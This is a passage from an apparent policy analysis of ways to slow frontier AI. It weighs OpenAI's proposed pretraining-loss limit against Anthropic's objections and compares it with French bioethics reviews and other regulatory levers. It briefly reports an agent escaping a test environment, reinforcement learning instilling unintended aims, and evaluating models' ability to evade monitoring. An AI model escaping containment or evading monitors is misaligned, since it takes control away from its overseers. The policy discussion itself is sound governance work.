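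A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss, also called log-perplexity, of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower figures mean better prediction. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. He proposed that developers hold at a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

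The advantage is that nobody would have to forecast when the capability will arrive, because the rule would take effect when it did, whether in six months or six years. The number is also easy to compute, and a developer knows it before the model reaches any customer.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks of using it as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, sets out these drawbacks with his figures.

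First, loss doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. During reinforcement learning, a later stage, developers reward the model for good answers, which can add a lot of ability without changing the loss.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | General capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1's | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o's | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |
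| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5's | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could avoid the limit by adjusting its training to make the loss look worse, with almost no loss of ability in the finished model. The third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give a model aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of training environments contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan is commenting on a rival's proposal, but the figures about OpenAI's models support his first point well.

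A further problem is easier to fix. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120, but one company's system divides it into 100 tokens and the other's into 150, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8. The second model then looks far closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character on the same text would remove the difference.

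Kaplan would keep loss but add three other measures: how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The combination would be harder to game than loss alone, but it would also be harder to turn into a single threshold that an inspector could check, and people could argue about how much weight to give each measure.

By 5 December the proposal had led to a public exchange between two rivals, but nothing binding on either of them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI had not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, by contrast, named the experiments to stop and asked a specific agency to write the rules.

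OpenAI also reports that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, "at a real competitive cost". It argues for shared limits because a cautious company should not have to accept this disadvantage alone. Berg's colleagues had less to lose, since a biologist who waited a year risked losing a publication rather than a market.

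### Reviews on a fixed date

France passed its first bioethics laws in July 1994 and required Parliament to re-examine them within five years. Each later version has included a similar clause, so no scandal or court ruling is needed to reopen the subject.

| Law | Review due by | Next law passed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 1999 | 2004 | 5 years |
| 2004 | 2009 | 2011 | 2 years |
| 2011 | 2018 | 2021 | 3 years |
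| 2021 | 2028 | – | – |

Since 2011, France's national ethics committee has had to organise a public debate before any major reform. It held one in the first half of 2018 and published its opinion that September. The government introduced a bill in July 2019, and Parliament passed it two years later, after a long dispute over whether single women and lesbian couples should have access to IVF. The 2021 law also set a fourteen-day limit on growing embryos for research, 37 years after the Warnock report.

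Every French revision has been late because missing the date has no consequence. The old law stays in force, so delay benefits those who prefer it. Australia's review of its 2002 cloning laws began on time and led to an amending Act, although that owed as much to a few determined senators as to the schedule.

An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators to revisit a rule than a review date does. The American ban on federal funding for embryo research lapses each year unless Congress renews it, and Congress has done so for three decades because the ban is attached to a spending bill that has to pass. But a useful rule can disappear if legislators are deadlocked when it expires. Compared with a review date, an expiry date therefore favours people who would rather have no rule over those who like the existing one.

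### The levers that frontier AI already has

| Mechanism | Time in the record | Position for frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive action | 8 days | Available, but reaches mainly public money and contracts |
| Pause by researchers | 23 months from pause to guidelines | One company's pause in September; no joint one |
| Voluntary licensing | 8 months after the report | Outside evaluators, who cannot refuse permission |
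| Emergency statute | 19 days | Possible where a government has a majority and a bill |
| Delegated powers | 5 and 23 months after the advice | In the EU; not in Britain |
| Code under a statute | About 20 months from draft to enforcement | In force in the EU |
| Limit on measured capability | No example yet | Proposed, with no agreed figure |
| Scheduled review | 7 to 10 years between French laws | In the AI Act and California's law |

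The European Union has the most options because it has already passed its statute. It can enforce duties on the developers of advanced models, and the Commission can, without a new Act, change the computing threshold that puts a model in the strictest class. The EU can also order a company to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market, but it has no practical way to stop the company from building the model in California.

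An American president could act within days, as Clinton did, by attaching conditions to federal grants and contracts, which would give developers that want government business a reason to comply. But private investors pay for most frontier AI, so the president would again have to ask for a voluntary moratorium on privately funded work. California's law directs a state department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

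Voluntary arrangements need no statute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place independent evaluators from several organisations inside the company. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how much AI research AI itself performs. The plan resembles Britain's Voluntary Licensing Authority of 1985, but that body decided whether to approve a clinic or laboratory, while the evaluators can only describe what they find. Companies could voluntarily give evaluators the right to withhold approval, and a public record of refusals would make them harder to ignore.

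A joint pause is harder to arrange than one company's restraint because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Companies might therefore want a government's permission, or a statute, before signing a binding agreement. Developers can avoid some of this difficulty if each adopts the same limit separately, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea, but then any of them could drop it.

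Most of the faster mechanisms depend on a statute, and Britain has none that gives ministers delegated powers over AI developers like those they have over fertility techniques. A short Act could create the powers over model access, incident reports and deployment that the business committee found missing, and leave the technical thresholds to regulations that both Houses must approve. Parliament might reasonably limit these powers to the most capable systems, as it limited the 2008 power to mitochondrial disease.

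Whether to give those powers to a new regulator is a separate choice. In *Foundations for the future*, Stix (2021) observes that governments facing an unexpected change often turn to existing institutions because that can be quicker than building new ones. Stix adds that a new institution may sometimes be quicker than reforming an unsuitable old one, and that institutions are hard to change once they exist. The speed of using an existing institution probably matters most for a law passed in a hurry. The AI Security Institute already has staff who can test models, whereas Canada spent years setting up an agency that closed after the Supreme Court removed most of its responsibilities.

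Britain could still pass emergency legislation after a serious incident, and the 2001 cloning ban shows that Parliament can create a new crime in under three weeks. But in 2001 ministers knew exactly which act they wanted to forbid and could describe it in one sentence. Nobody has yet written an equivalent sentence for an AI system that people might be unable to control. A government could ask a commission to start drafting one now, without first passing a statute.
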